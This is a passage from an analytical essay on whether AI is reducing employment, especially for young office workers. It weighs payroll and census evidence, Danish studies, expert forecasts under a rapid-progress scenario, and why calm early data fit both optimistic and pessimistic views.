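| Education | Pandemic schooling may have left graduates less prepared | The gap halves, to about 9 points |

(These estimates compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth.)

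The interest-rate test may miss how high interest rates affect office hiring, because its measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. The test for over-hiring is better. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations boomed in 2020, but by November 2022 it had returned to roughly its 2018–19 level relative to other jobs. If this were simply a correction for over-hiring, the relative decline should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points.

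Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. In the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, graduates never make up more than 35 percent of workers, so a problem affecting graduates would look much like one caused by AI. AI may also be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. If so, controlling for education hides part of AI's real effect.

The size of the gap outside ADP's clients is also in doubt. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed in the payroll data, but only 2.2 points behind in a large census survey, where the margin of error included zero. Within professional, information and financial services, the gap was similar in both sources, at 23 and 21 points. This suggests that beginners in office work are having real trouble, but that the 19 percent figure overstates the problem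 for young people as a whole.

The best reason to doubt that AI is the cause comes from Danish data. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had near-zero effects on pay and employment up to 2024. Young Danes' employment also fell in exposed occupations, but Karger, Kuusela and colleagues point out in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) that the falls had no link to whether a firm had adopted AI. This is evidence against the simple explanation that firms buy AI and stop recruiting. But some firms may have stopped recruiting in anticipation of AI, or lost customers to rivals that used it.

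### New work and re-employment

*BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reassures readers in a headline that 60 percent of today's jobs did not exist in 1940, but this misreads Autor and colleagues' count of job titles. Their count can still be used to estimate how quickly workers move into new titles. If 60 percent of workers did so over 78 years at a steady rate, about 1.2 percent did so each year. At that rate, by late 2026 about 5 percent of workers should have titles added since ChatGPT's release.

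Nobody can yet use official lists of job titles to check whether AI is repeating the past, because officials add a title only after enough people have reported it. A count of titles also wouldn't measure whether employers need people for the new work, which is the main question. "AI supervisor" might become a common job for a few years before AI takes over the work. More convincing evidence would be new occupations in which employers kept hiring people, at decent pay, after AI had improved enough to try the work.

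Re-employment takes even longer to judge. Jacobson and colleagues needed up to six years of earnings records after each job loss, so a similar study of people who lose jobs to AI in 2026 would appear in the 2030s. It wouldn't include people who never got a first job. They are better compared with girls who reached working age after their town's telephone exchange went automatic. Those girls found work about as often as girls had before the change.

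Young Americans have not done quite as well. In the payroll data, 57 percent of the jobs held by people aged 22 to 25 were in exposed occupations, so an 11 percent fall in those jobs cut the group's total employment by about 6 percent. Growth in other occupations made up for most of that, leaving the total 1.9 percent lower. Over the same period, employment of people aged 35 to 40 rose 11 percent. The payroll data don't show whether the young people who went into other occupations were happy with the jobs they found.

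### Forecasts under rapid progress

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent track records and members of the public from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked how respondents expected AI to affect the American economy, then described three levels of AI ability by 2030 and asked for forecasts under each. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most thinking and physical tasks, including all the work of freelance programmers and paralegals, and matches their cost and reliability. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance.

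Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists what the economists expected if it happened:

| | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

With slow population growth, output per person would slightly exceed Gordon's ceiling. An unemployment rate of 6 percent is unremarkable, but it leaves out people who have given up looking for work. Together, the second and third rows imply that the share of adults with jobs would fall from 60 percent to 52 percent. In the survey, experts attributed about half the fall in participation to AI, or around 10 million lost jobs. Detecting mass job losses therefore requires tracking the share of adults with jobs as well as the unemployment rate.

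These forecasts don't give an optimist independent support for the argument from the record, because the economists justified their expectation of near-normal growth partly by historical averages and by how earlier general-purpose technologies had spread. The experts surveyed also disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so faster progress in AI would not by itself settle their dispute.

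### Why calm data fit both views

Job growth in the early years of AI is weak evidence about what comes next, because someone who expects AI to repeat the past and someone who expects a break can both predict several calm years first. Handloom weavers had their best years after machines had taken over spinning, and in some models of full automation, wages rise until shortly before they collapse. Alex Tabarrok, an economist who thinks the transition will be slow, told Fortune that "the only thing AI has done is increase the number of jobs" (*You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong*, 2026). Even if that is exactly right, a later break would still be possible.

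A simple calculation shows how little the calm should change anyone's mind. Suppose a person thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an eventual break. They would expect calm data at this stage with a probability of 95 percent if AI is repeating the past, and 80 percent if a break is coming. After seeing calm data, they should lower their estimate of a break to

(0.2 × 0.80) / (0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 17.4 percent

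The fall would be larger for someone who had expected a break to be obvious by now. A person who predicted in 2023 that half of office jobs would be gone by 2026 was wrong.

Job losses from AI may also not appear until the next recession. *This unprecedented shift in unemployment suggests AI could strand white-collar knowledge workers* (Ma, 2025) describes the possibility that office workers will lose jobs in a downturn and not get them back in the recovery. While business is good, managers have little reason to dismiss experienced staff whom AI could partly replace, and can just leave vacancies unfilled, but a recession forces them to decide whether to keep those staff. Job losses early in a recession would be weak evidence of AI's effect, since recessions have always destroyed jobs. Better evidence would be whether employers were hiring office workers again two or three years later, once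 output had recovered.
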